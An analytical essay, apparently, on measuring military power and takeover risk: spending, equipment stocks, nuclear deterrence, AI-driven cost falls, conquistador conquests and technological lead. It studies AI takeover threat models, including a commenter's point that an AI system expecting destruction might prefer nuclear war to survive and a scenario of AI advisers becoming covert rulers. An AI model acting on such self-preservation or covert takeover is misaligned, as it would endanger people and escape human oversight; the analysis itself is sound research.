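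All parity rates also assume that the things compared are alike. A Chinese conscript who serves for two years may be cheap, but Fravel and colleagues doubt that he is as effective as an American professional with much longer service. They also check the budgets against actual forces. China has fewer modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect if it spent the 700 billion dollars a year that some American politicians have claimed.

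### Decades of budgets

Many military assets last a long time, so an armed force fights with what it has bought over many years. *Military Expenditure, Force Potential, and Relative Military Power* (Hildebrandt, 1980) proposed adjusting military spending to account for this. A later RAND study, *Long-Term Economic and Military Trends, 1950-2010* (Wolf, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 1989), directly estimated a country's stock of military capital, defined as its equipment and construction, less depreciation. Each year's stock is what remains of last year's plus whatever the country has added.

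Counting past purchases as well as current spending widens the American lead over China. In constant dollars, China's military spending rose from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. Suppose it grew at a steady rate, the United States spent $954 billion in each of those years, and everything bought lost a tenth of its value every year. The purchases from those twenty years would then be worth about $2.0 trillion for China and $8.4 trillion for the United States. The American total would be 4.2 times China's, while the American budget for 2025 was 2.8 times China's. The calculation includes wages and fuel, which don't last, but the ratio would be the same if both countries spent an equal share of their budgets on lasting equipment.

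A budget can also rise much faster than a stock. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and American spending could reach $1.5 trillion in 2027 if President Trump's latest proposal passes, according to Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion*. That would be 57% above the 2025 figure. In the example, the stock would grow by only about 10% over the same two years.

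Meisel and colleagues built their Military Equipment Index from counts of the aircraft, ships, tanks and other medium and heavy equipment that more than 180 countries owned from 1970 to 2015. They sort each type of equipment into technological generations and give each generation a weight. They then multiply the number of items a country owns in each generation by that weight and express the country's total as a share of the world total.

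| Country, 2015 | Share of world military spending | Share of world equipment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | 30.5% |
| China | 13% | 8.7% |
| Russia | 4% | 9.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 5.2% | 1% |

Military budgets understated Russia's equipment, because Russia still owned much of what the Soviet Union had built, and overstated China's, because China had begun spending heavily only recently. A newcomer that might overtake the rest would therefore show up sooner in budgets than in stocks of equipment, but budgets could easily make it look stronger than it yet was.

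The index relies on expert judgement for its weights. It includes stored equipment, on the assumption that most of it could return to service within a year, but leaves out small arms, training, geography and morale. Meisel and colleagues themselves point to Arab armies that lost to much smaller and worse-equipped opponents.

A new weapon can also make existing stocks nearly worthless. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which were the most numerous. A commenter in the 2019 discussion recalled that in such periods every country with the shipyards to build the new type could restart the race from scratch. Shipbuilding capacity may then predict future strength better than the size of the existing fleet.

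An actor must also keep control of its military stock to use it. In 1989, Wolf and colleagues projected that by 2010 the American stock might be anywhere from 30% smaller to 20% larger than the Soviet one. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and its successor states divided the stock among themselves.

### Resisting and conquering

Nuclear weapons create a larger gap between spending and strength than any exchange rate does. Pakistan and North Korea spend far less on their armed forces than their rivals do, but an invader of either would risk losing its own cities. Pakistan spent $11.9 billion in 2025, about an eighth of what India spent and an eightieth of what the United States spent. South Korea spent $47.8 billion, more than North Korea's entire output, according to Winter-Levy.

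Resistance takes few resources because an attacker who wants to escape retaliation must destroy or intercept practically every warhead, while the defender needs only a few to survive. Suppose a state keeps 100 warheads in separate places and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each warhead, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. If the state has only ten warheads, an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each one has a 60% chance of destroying them all, so a small arsenal needs to be well hidden.

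The calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. But sinking a submarine destroys all the missiles aboard, and a technique that finds one submarine may find the rest. States reduce this risk by spreading their warheads across silos, submarines and trucks, so that a single discovery cannot expose them all.

Nuclear weapons do not let their owner conquer other countries, because warheads cannot occupy a city or collect its taxes. A threat to destroy a foreign capital unless the country surrenders is also harder to believe than a threat to retaliate against an invader. A state being invaded has nothing left to lose, while a state demanding surrender would destroy what it wanted to rule and might suffer retaliation itself. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, though its arsenal was small at first, and in those years it did not prevent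 communist governments from taking power across eastern Europe or the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

The power to resist and the power to take over therefore need separate measures. The power to resist is the damage an actor can still do after an attack, compared with what the attacker is willing to suffer. The power to take over is the ability to disarm or subdue others and then keep control of them. North Korea may score high on the power to resist but close to zero on the power to take over.

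An actor's share of world military strength doesn't show this difference, because it is calculated from everybody's combined strength. A would-be conqueror has to overcome each nuclear arsenal, and one failure is enough to prevent a complete takeover. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one of them had a 90% chance of overcoming each of the other eight, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of overcoming all eight would be 43%. An actor with 95% of the world's military spending might therefore be unable to take over the world, and one with far less might succeed if it found a way to disarm the nuclear states.

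Deterrence also has limits. It did not stop India and Pakistan from fighting with combat aircraft, drones and missiles in May 2025. And it works only on an attacker with something to lose, so an arsenal might deter another state but not an AI system that expected people to destroy it. A commenter in the 2019 discussion pointed out that such a system might prefer a nuclear war it would probably lose, because the war could distract its enemies and give it some chance of surviving.

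### An AI lead and nuclear deterrence

If an AI lead allowed a country to disarm its rivals, they could no longer resist, and military capacity would again decide who could take over. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this could happen by the mid-2030s. An attacker today would have to destroy silos, submarines and mobile launchers before the defender could fire, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that cost, rather than physics, has made such an attack infeasible.

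He compares the two sides with a cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a dollar of spending by the other. In his example, a nuclear missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, so the defender can add missiles more cheaply than the attacker can add interceptors. He expects AI to do most of the design, engineering and paperwork for military hardware and to cut the hardware's cost by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford large networks of satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

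Missile defence matters so much because each layer only has to stop the warheads that the last one missed. If the attacker in the earlier example destroys 95 of every 100 warheads and its interceptors stop 90% of the rest, its chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.6% to 61%. That still leaves a 39% chance of losing at least one city, which few governments would accept.

Pimpale's figures for cost are less convincing than his account of why cost matters. In his example of how AI could reverse the ratio of interceptor to missile prices, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from 10 million dollars to 100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring it down to 1 million, the price of the missile. Even a tenfold fall is hard to get from his evidence, which is the financial accounts of two rocket launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research, development and administration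 make up between about half and 70% of their spending. If AI did all of that for free and changed nothing else, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further fall has to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale expects savings there too, because much of the price of a component covers its design and testing. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over 100,000 dollars, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

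He considers three ways a lagging country could respond. It could build more missiles, but would fall behind if the leader could neutralise each one for less than it cost to build. It could sabotage the leader's AI projects, but only early on, and the more extreme methods would probably start a war. Or it could propose a treaty, which the leader would have little reason to sign.

The best reply is the one Davidson gave Kokotajlo, that the lagging country will have good AI too. Pimpale assumes that the lagging country's costs stay the same while the leader's fall. But Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, according to estimates collected in a 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. If AI cuts the cost of hardware tenfold, the gap between the two countries' costs reaches tenfold only if the lead is at least as long as the fall takes.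 A country seven months behind pays only about 14% more than the leader at any given time if costs fall steadily over ten years, and up to 3.8 times as much if the whole fall takes place within one year.

This reply is weaker if the lagging country has good models but too few chips to run them on the same scale. It also fails if Kokotajlo is right that a lag of months would be too long. Still, the leader would have to build and launch thousands of satellites and interceptors, and its rivals could count them in orbit. The rivals would probably have years to add warheads or find new ways to hide them. The danger in those years, as Pimpale notes, is that frightened governments may give themselves less time to decide whether a warning of attack is real.

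### AI added to an existing arsenal

Another argument from the 2019 discussion needs no large fall in costs. The commenter who proposed the nuclear strategy software described earlier imagined a program that chose targets and planned nuclear operations very well, much as other programs play board games. It was not superintelligent, and many companies could write it. The United States, Russia and China had arsenals large enough to benefit from it. If the software gave one of them an advantage of 1,000 Elo points, the commenter's figure, it would turn even odds against another into odds of about 316 to 1. The first to have it would gain a temporary decisive strategic advantage, though the commenter doubted that any of them would risk a first strike.

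In a simple model of this idea, strength is the size of an arsenal multiplied by the quality of the software that directs it. A program that doubles the effectiveness of 100 missiles is then worth as much as 100 more missiles, but it is worth only one more to an actor with one missile and nothing to an actor with none. The commenter thought the same held for surveillance systems, drone factories and large collections of data, which the biggest military powers mostly control. On this view, a moderate advance in AI gives the most power to states that are already strong, unless a company or an AI system could gain control of their weapons through a cyberattack.

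Multiplication is the wrong rule if AI replaces old weapons. According to SIPRI, Russia has made up for part of its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles with large numbers of cheap drones. If software and cheap drones can do the work of an expensive air force, a newcomer can skip the decades of spending that built the older stock, although it still needs factories. The commenter's argument is strongest for his own example, nuclear weapons, because they are harder to replace.

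An armed force has to be able to use the AI it gets. According to the article in The Cipher Brief, America's lead of a few months is almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to turn new AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former American defence official, told the publication that most military AI projects get stuck between prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to older systems not designed for AI. Most also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

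The article doesn't measure the delay, and a long delay doesn't by itself cancel a lead. If two armed forces each need three years to absorb a new system, the one that gets it seven months earlier also fields it seven months earlier. The lead disappears only if the leader takes at least seven months longer than its rival to absorb the system. That could easily happen when absorption takes years, and Estes similarly warns that a three-month lead can vanish if the other side is better at using AI. War can also shorten the process. Ukraine has built AI into drone operations while fighting, and the article's sources think the United States is still learning from it. An armed force's peacetime pace may therefore be a poor guide to how fast it would adopt AI once it was losing a war.

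## The case against both: conquests by small forces

In the early sixteenth century, small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese defeated opponents who had far more people, wealth and soldiers. Anyone comparing the two sides' output or armies beforehand would have expected the Europeans to lose. If Kokotajlo interprets these campaigns correctly, both measures can fail to predict a takeover.

### Three campaigns

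Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against the orders of his superiors. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés went there as a guest, took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and governed through him for some months. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army. But the people of the capital rebelled, and in the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They returned in May 1521. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés then had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, and the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. The city surrendered on 13 August.

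Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic and a civil war had weakened it. Atahualpa, who had just won the war against his brother, agreed to meet the Spaniards. Pizarro ambushed and captured him, killed his attendants, and for months gave the empire orders through him. He then had Atahualpa killed, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals, and ruled through Manco Inca, a member of the royal family. Manco escaped in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Inca resistance in the mountains lasted until 1572, so the conquest took forty years to complete.

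Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out in 1506 to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, some local allies and more support from home than the Spaniards had. His enemies sometimes had more cannons, and he did not benefit from plague or civil war. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. In 1513 he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that he completed the plan by 1513.

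Kokotajlo treats all three cases as close to private groups conquering states, because Spain and Portugal committed only a small part of their strength. That description fits Cortés better than Pizarro, who had a royal licence, or Afonso, whom the king appointed governor. Kokotajlo himself notes that the Spaniards may have got their first audiences by claiming to speak for a large state.

### How small the forces were

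The figures for the first landings are reliable. Bernal Díaz, who sailed with Cortés, counted 508 soldiers, about 100 sailors and 16 horses. Historians usually put Pizarro's force at 168 men, 62 of them on horseback.

Estimates for the siege of Tenochtitlan differ much more. Fewer than one attacker in a hundred was a Spaniard, according to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*. With 1,000 Spaniards, that implies more than 100,000 attackers, which is within Kokotajlo's range. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall puts the ratio at 200 local fighters for every Spaniard and thinks the combined force was four to five times as large as the enemy's. With 1,000 Spaniards, that implies only 40,000 to 50,000 defenders, well below the lowest figure Kokotajlo gives. All these numbers come from men who wanted rewards from the Spanish crown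 and so had reason to exaggerate the odds against them, as HistoryNet warns.

In the 2019 exchange, Kokotajlo guessed that Cortés started with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and about 1/10,000 of its military power. His own figures for 1521 don't support the military guess, since 500 men against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors is a ratio of between 1/160 and 1/600.

Kokotajlo guessed that 1/10,000 of Mexico's armed force could probably have beaten Cortés's first band, a test that accounts for the quality of the troops, which head counts ignore. Even if Mexico had 300,000 warriors, that would be thirty men. In the late summer of 1519, Cortés marched into Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy at war with the Aztecs. By HistoryNet's account, he had 300 Spaniards and 50 local warriors when about 3,000 Tlaxcalans ambushed them. They held out until dusk, and then through several larger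 attacks. Since 3,000 men are 1/100 of 300,000, his band must have had at least about a hundredth of the region's military power by Kokotajlo's test, a hundred times what he guessed.

The guess about income is probably also too low. If the empire had 5 million people, the 500 Spaniards equalled 1/10,000 of its population, and an income share of 1/100,000 would give each Spaniard a tenth of the average income. A textbook reproduced in the American Historical Association's *What the Textbooks Have to Say* puts the population at 21 million. Even then, each Spaniard would have had less than half the average income, which is hard to believe of men who arrived with ships, horses and steel swords.

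These corrections make the puzzle smaller but don't remove it. An actor with 1/10,000 of a region's strength needs about twelve doublings to reach half, while one with 1/600 needs about eight and one with 1/160 about six. If strength is measured by head count, Cortés's estimated chance in 1519 against the Aztecs alone is still less than 1% under the contest function with m = 1.

### The argument for a hidden quantity

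Kokotajlo compares Western Europe with Mexico. Suppose that whoever has more of some quantity wins, and that Cortés landed with one unit of it. Since he won, all of Mexico must have had less than one unit. Spain had several orders of magnitude more than Cortés, say 1,000 units, and Western Europe had at least ten times as much as Spain, so Western Europe had more than 10,000 times as much as Mexico. Yet Kokotajlo took the two regions to be similar in population and output, so the quantity can't be output or anything that follows it closely. The quantity must also have grown much faster in Europe than in Mexico for a long time, even though the Industrial Revolution was still centuries away.

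The last step shows less than it seems to. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If Europe built up that lead over a thousand years, the quantity doubled there relative to Mexico about every 75 years, which means it grew about 0.9 percentage points a year faster. That was fast for the Middle Ages, but slow enough for ordinary statistics to track. Evidence that the quantity can change by orders of magnitude within a few years has to come from the campaigns themselves.

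Inferring Spain's ability to conquer from Cortés's assumes that this ability adds up, so that a country with a thousand times as many soldiers has a thousand times as much of it. Soldiers and ships do roughly add up, but knowledge doesn't, because a thousand captains who all know how to take a port don't know a thousand times as much as one of them. If the ability to conquer is mostly knowledge, Spain had little more of it than Cortés did, and the enormous gap between the continents disappears.

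The argument also assumes that Mexico resisted as one side. By 1521 much of Mexico was fighting for Cortés, so he did not need more of the quantity being measured than all of Mexico had.

### Skill and experience

Kokotajlo thinks the missing quantity was somewhat better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, so he thinks the weapons can't have been the whole advantage. He guesses that the conquerors' skill came from experience, since he doubts that one small corner of Europe happened to produce several military geniuses at once. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had never dealt with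 such invaders.

An advantage in experience could well be short-lived, because experience loses much of its value once the other side has it too. A comment beneath the post cites Japan in the 1850s, which faced Western powers with far better technology but stayed independent and modernised. The commenter attributes this to Japan's rulers being no less experienced in strategy and diplomacy.

But nobody has found a way to measure this skill except by its results. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020, Kokotajlo argued against the idea that a conqueror needs more strength than everyone else combined. In the discussion that followed, he suggested comparing what an actor looks able to defeat on paper with what it actually defeats. From a list of the conquistadors' equipment, he would have expected them to beat a force ten times their size. They beat empires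 four orders of magnitude larger than themselves, about a thousand times more than he would have expected. This multiplier can be calculated only after a war, so it can't be used to give advance warning of a conquest.

A commenter also doubted that the multiplier measured an advantage at all. The commenter argued that if conquering one group helps an actor conquer the next, the final extent of the conquest depends mainly on how many people there are to conquer. The commenter compared this with great fortunes, since the richest people are good enough to stay in charge of businesses that grow to the size of the world market, without being a million times cleverer or luckier than average. Kokotajlo agreed and gave up the multiplier.

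Suppose an actor starts with 500 followers, and each follower, including each new one, recruits 0.9 more on average. The total levels off at 5,000. If each recruits 1.1 instead, the total keeps growing until nobody is left to recruit. A modest improvement in persuasiveness can therefore turn a band of 5,000 into a force that controls a continent, and there may be no underlying advantage that grows a thousandfold along with the outcome.

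### Strength that depends on the opponent and the place

There may also be no single quantity that measures an actor's ability to take over. The fighting in Tlaxcala gives some support to this view, because the same two armies had different strengths by day and by night. By day, Spanish guns and crossbows outranged most Tlaxcalan weapons, and volleys repeatedly broke up Tlaxcalan attacks. The Tlaxcalans then attacked at night, when the Spaniards could not see far enough to use that range. The Tlaxcalans knew where the Spaniards were and could shoot several times as fast. But Spanish horsemen, who had needed infantry to protect them by day, could now charge without it, and they broke the attack on one side.

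Terrain mattered just as much in Peru. During Manco's rebellion, one Inca general's soldiers trapped columns of Spanish cavalry in mountain gorges and rolled boulders down on them. When the general attacked Lima, on the coastal plain, horsemen defeated his army and killed him.

Kokotajlo argued that Portugal's advantages in technology and experience were mainly naval, in reply to a commenter who objected that it had taken trading ports rather than whole civilisations. If so, a Portuguese force could be the strongest in the Indian Ocean but weak a few days' march inland. Rating its sea and land power separately would have predicted both its victories and their limits. Afonso also tried to hold little territory, which makes his success with Portugal's small share of output less puzzling.

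The value of a force can also depend on its allies. In Mexican warfare, each army tried to break the other's line and attack its flanks. Both sides had the same weapons, and the larger army almost always won, according to HistoryNet. Spanish guns and crossbows could break the line, but there were too few Spaniards to exploit the gap, so they needed the Tlaxcalans, who had enough men. The same 250 Spaniards who could barely survive a battle on their own might decide one when they fought beside a Tlaxcalan army. Like the strategic software that is worthless to a company without missiles, Spanish weapons multiplied the strength of whoever already had an army.

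A measure can partly allow for these effects by rating fleets, cavalry and infantry separately and taking into account where the fighting will happen. But the more of these ratings it needs, the harder it is to say in general how close anyone is to taking over the world.

### Borrowed armies

The simplest explanation for Cortés's victory in Mexico is that he had the larger army by the end. Restall denies in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that a few outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires, and the approximate size of Cortés's forces over two years supports his view.

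| Date | Spaniards | Local fighters on their side |
|---|---|---|
| April 1519, landing | 500 | none |
| August 1519, march inland | 300 | 50 |
| Autumn 1519, after peace with Tlaxcala | 250 | several thousand |
| June 1520, before the flight from Tenochtitlan | 1,000 to 2,000 | 12,000 |
| July 1520, on the retreat to Tlaxcala | 600 | 800 |
| May 1521, start of the siege | 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 |

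The number of local fighters fell by more than 90% within about a week in the summer of 1520, then grew at least a hundredfold in ten months. So a quantity behind this takeover did rise and fall by orders of magnitude, as Kokotajlo said it must. But this quantity was the number of people fighting on one side, which the Aztecs could see.

Whether ordinary military capacity predicts the result depends on whose figures are right. The next table applies the contest function to the two armies at the siege, assuming that an army's strength depends only on its number of troops.

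| Estimate | Attackers per defender | Attackers' chance, m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, fewest attackers and most defenders | 0.27 | 21% | 7% |
| Kokotajlo, most attackers and fewest defenders | 2.5 | 72% | 86% |
| Restall | 4 to 5 | 80% to 83% | 94% to 96% |

If Restall is right, a head count in May 1521 would have clearly predicted the winner. Kokotajlo's figures do not clearly favor either side, but the attackers also had cannons and armed boats, and hunger and smallpox were killing the defenders. On either set of figures, counting soldiers predicted the outcome far better at the start of the siege than at the landing two years earlier.

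Peru doesn't fit this reading. When Pizarro ambushed Atahualpa, he had no large allied army, and tens of thousands of Inca soldiers were camped nearby. A head count on the morning of the ambush would have been as misleading as one made when he landed. Pizarro won by capturing Atahualpa, whose orders the army obeyed. The size of the Inca army hardly changed that day, but much of its value passed to the Spaniards, because for months its commanders were afraid of getting Atahualpa killed. Pizarro added local armies of his own only later. The quantity that changed quickly in Peru was command, which a side can lose in an hour if it depends on one person.

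### Who won in 1521

Counting allied soldiers as Cortés's is also a problem, because he did not fully command them. HistoryNet calls the conquest a Tlaxcalan victory that the Spaniards claimed as their own. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for nearly sixty years and was losing. It could have destroyed Cortés in 1519, when he had lost 50 of his 300 men and was running out of food and ammunition. But its ruling council ordered its army to stop fighting, partly because of a rivalry between two of its rulers and partly because Spanish weapons could help it against the Aztecs. Its general, Xicotencatl, at first ignored the order.

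The allies also remained free to leave. At the end of June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the besiegers then went home, according to Oxford University Press, and came back in July when the defenders were retreating. A count of the attackers at the beginning of July would have been very different from one taken a month later.

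The fall of Tenochtitlan did not give the Spaniards control of Mexico either. Two of the allied states, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, were then well placed to dominate the region, and about 1,000 Spaniards could not have ruled it against their will. Fighting in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years, and local soldiers still outnumbered Spaniards on the Spanish side. A head count in May 1521 therefore predicts the defeat of the Aztecs, but not that the smallest partner in the coalition would end up ruling the others.

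Kokotajlo asks why this didn't happen the other way round, with an ambitious local ruler playing the quarrelling Spaniards off against each other. He thinks the Spaniards' greater cunning is only part of the answer and doesn't claim to know the rest. One commenter on the 2020 talk pointed to how the Spaniards governed afterwards. They left most local rulers in place, took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and treated favoured groups such as the Tlaxcalans better. Each local state thus had something to lose by rebelling, and none could have succeeded without the others' help. The Spaniards could also expect more Spaniards to arrive by ship, while repeated epidemics reduced the local population.

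### Disease, disarray and luck

Readers' main objection to Kokotajlo's post concerned disease. Matthew Barnett and others argued that smallpox and other European diseases had devastated American societies and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. On this view, the conquests are weak evidence of what a small force can do to a healthy opponent. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise on Cortés, also treats viruses as at least as important as military technology.

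Kokotajlo replied that disease had played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that it could not have reduced the Aztecs' or Incas' strength by more than about 90%, or one order of magnitude, while their advantage in size was four orders. Barnett thought that a society which loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because it can no longer organise itself. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the 90%, his reply depends on the guess of 1/10,000. If Cortés started at between 1/160 and 1/600 of the Aztecs' strength, a tenfold loss on their side would bring him to between 1/16 and 1/60. Disease would then account for more than a third of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, instead of a quarter. But smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, so it can't have changed the ratio that much.

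Disease seems to have mattered at different stages in the two conquests. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and taken Moctezuma hostage. It later killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out, and weakened Tenochtitlan before the siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived. Their deaths led to the war between Atahualpa and his brother, so disease and civil war can't be treated as separate explanations for the conquest of Peru.

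Barnett also argued that if small forces win only against societies in disarray, whatever causes the disarray deserves more attention than the small force that takes advantage of it. In response to him and others, Kokotajlo qualified his conclusion to say that small forces can win such victories at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He thought this condition was not very restrictive, since ordinary rebellions and wars between great powers also produce factions willing to join an outsider. He later withdrew the condition after reading three long history books.

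The condition that the opponent be in disarray should probably stay for Peru, but it doesn't fit Mexico. In 1519 the Aztecs were the strongest power in the region and were slowly winning their war against neighboring Tlaxcala, though many of their subjects resented them. An outsider may need only an opponent with enemies, which is much more common than one in collapse.

Kokotajlo may also have picked rare successes from a long list of failures. He answers that three such conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades and that dozens of lesser conquerors followed. He had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he predicted that a third case would exist and found it with a short search. When asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

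The successful prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who searches for a successful conqueror will find one, however many others failed. Some of the failures were also more serious than parties getting lost. The Maya of Champotón drove off a Spanish expedition in 1517 and killed about half of its men. Afonso took part in a disastrous attack on Calicut in 1510, and Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. The three successes are also not independent, since Pizarro imitated Cortés.

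Luck alone is still a poor explanation. If a force like Cortés's had a 1 in 160 chance of success, the chance of even one conquest in twenty attempts would be only 12%. Small European forces clearly did better than expected for their size, but we can't tell from three selected cases how often this happened.

### Alliances as a source of power

In his talk, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. A conqueror can start small, defeat rivals one at a time and use each defeated rival against the next. People also join whoever they expect others to join, so a claimant who looks likely to win gains followers without fighting for them.

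Fighting rivals one at a time is not enough by itself. At m = 1, an actor with 1/160 of the strength has one chance in 160 whether it fights its rivals together or one by one. Its odds improve only if others join it before it has beaten them. Tlaxcala did this when it made peace in a war it was winning.

A subject that changes sides counts twice, once as a loss to its old ruler and once as a gain to the ruler's enemies. Suppose an empire has 60% of a region's strength, including 15% from its subjects, and its enemies have 40%. If the subjects stay at home, the empire still leads by 45 to 40. If they join the enemy, it trails by 45 to 55. A newcomer with hardly any soldiers can cause this shift if it gives the subjects reason to think rebellion will succeed.

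An observer could have seen part of this danger before Cortés landed. The Aztecs ruled most of their territory indirectly, leaving local rulers in power as long as they paid tribute, which freed the Aztec army for other wars. Bueno Bravo (2015) argues that this kind of empire made it possible for Cortés to gain local support so quickly. Each subject city still had a government that could decide to change sides and soldiers to send. The Aztecs' total military strength was therefore impressive only if their subjects kept obeying them.

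Military capacity at the decisive moment may predict the outcome well, but measuring it then gives a late warning. The Aztecs had about twenty months between Tlaxcala's change of sides and the siege, and for most of that time a count of Cortés's soldiers showed little danger. A count of the people who might join him would have shown more danger. Such a count has to cover the whole region, because most of the strength Cortés eventually used belonged to others when he arrived. It also depends on guesses about loyalty, which are much less reliable than counts of soldiers.

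Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to AI. In his scenario, people with AI advisers defeat other people until the advisers are in effect the rulers, without a war between people and machines. The AI system might have no budget or weapons of its own, so measuring its resources would reveal nothing unusual. The money and arms would be counted as belonging to the people who followed its advice.

Conquests of this kind have so far stopped well short of the whole world. A commenter on the talk estimated that large premodern empires reached a limit of about 60 million people, perhaps an eighth of the world's population in 1500. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and broke up within a generation. Kokotajlo suggested that as an empire grows, messages take longer to cross it and its members have less reason to stick together, because outside enemies become weaker and more distant. Faster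 communication would reduce the delays but wouldn't give members more reason to stay united.

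## Technological lead, counted in years, as an alternative measure

Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors won because they had somewhat better technology and much more experience. His 2019 post, written before he studied those campaigns, used a measure based on technology alone. This measure, technological lead, is the time the followers would need to reach the leader's present technology. Counting the lead in years lets us compare actors of very different sizes, and even actors from different periods.

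### The world of thirty years earlier

Kokotajlo asked how the strongest state of a given year would have done against the entire world of thirty years before. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have had odds of winning of ten to one or better. One of his examples was Germany in 1939 against the world of about 1910. If he is right, a great power thirty years ahead of its contemporaries could have taken over the world.

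Most of his evidence concerns single types of weapon. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were obsolete themselves about a decade later. By "obsolete" he meant roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. He thought that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only the supply of ammunition would limit the newer ones. He also argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

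This evidence doesn't establish the thirty-year figure. A ship that can sink any older ship still runs out of shells, and it can't occupy a country. The peoples that the great powers colonised were often much more than thirty years behind in weapons.

The claim also implies that military strength grows far faster than output. Suppose the strongest state has a quarter of the world's strength and is ten times as strong as the whole world was thirty years earlier. The world's strength must then have grown fortyfold, doubling every 5.6 years. World output grew by about 2% a year in the early twentieth century, or 1.8-fold in thirty years. A state with a quarter of that output would have produced less than half as much as the whole world did thirty years earlier, so an observer who measured output would have expected it to lose.

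### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo reasoned that if AI sped progress up to ten to a hundred times its pace in the Industrial Revolution, the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage would shrink by the same factor. Thirty years would become three years at ten times the pace, and less than four months at a hundred times. He thought gaps of this length were common between technology projects.

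One of his conversions overstates the lead. He wrote that a six-month lead during the boom would be like one of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but at ten to a hundred times the speed, it would be like 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead therefore meets the thirty-year standard only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

The conversion assumes that everything the leader needs speeds up by the same factor. Kokotajlo later wrote that a thirty-year lead was probably not enough for much of history but became enough with the Industrial Revolution. That supports the claim that an actor needs a shorter lead when progress is faster, but not that the required lead shrinks in exact proportion. If research became a hundred times as fast and shipyards only ten times as fast, the followers might catch up before the leader had built many ships of the new type.

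### Germany, Afghanistan and Estonia

A commenter objected that a country sent back in time would leave behind the economy that supplied it. Germany in 1939 relied on foreign trade, including goods from the Soviet Union that Tsarist Russia could not have provided. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed and then use the industry there. If that failed, he thought Germany could reorganise its economy in a year or two and then conquer the world.

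The commenter answered that Germany had started the war without enough fuel and ammunition in reserve to finish conquering even western Europe. Europe in 1910 could not have produced fuel and steel in the quantity or quality a modern army needed, the commenter argued, so the German tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo admitted that this might be right.

The commenter also pointed out that European armies before 1914 had mostly lived off the land and used captured enemy equipment. By the First World War, countries' guns and railways differed so much that an army could no longer rely on using what it captured. A long technological lead may therefore make it harder for an invading army to supply itself locally. For example, Cortés could feed his horses in Mexico, but a tank division could hardly have refuelled in Belgium in 1910.

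A country that gets ahead of its contemporaries still has its suppliers, but foreign ones can stop selling to it, as the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines could in Davidson's example. The leader's technology may then be worth much less than its lead in years suggests.

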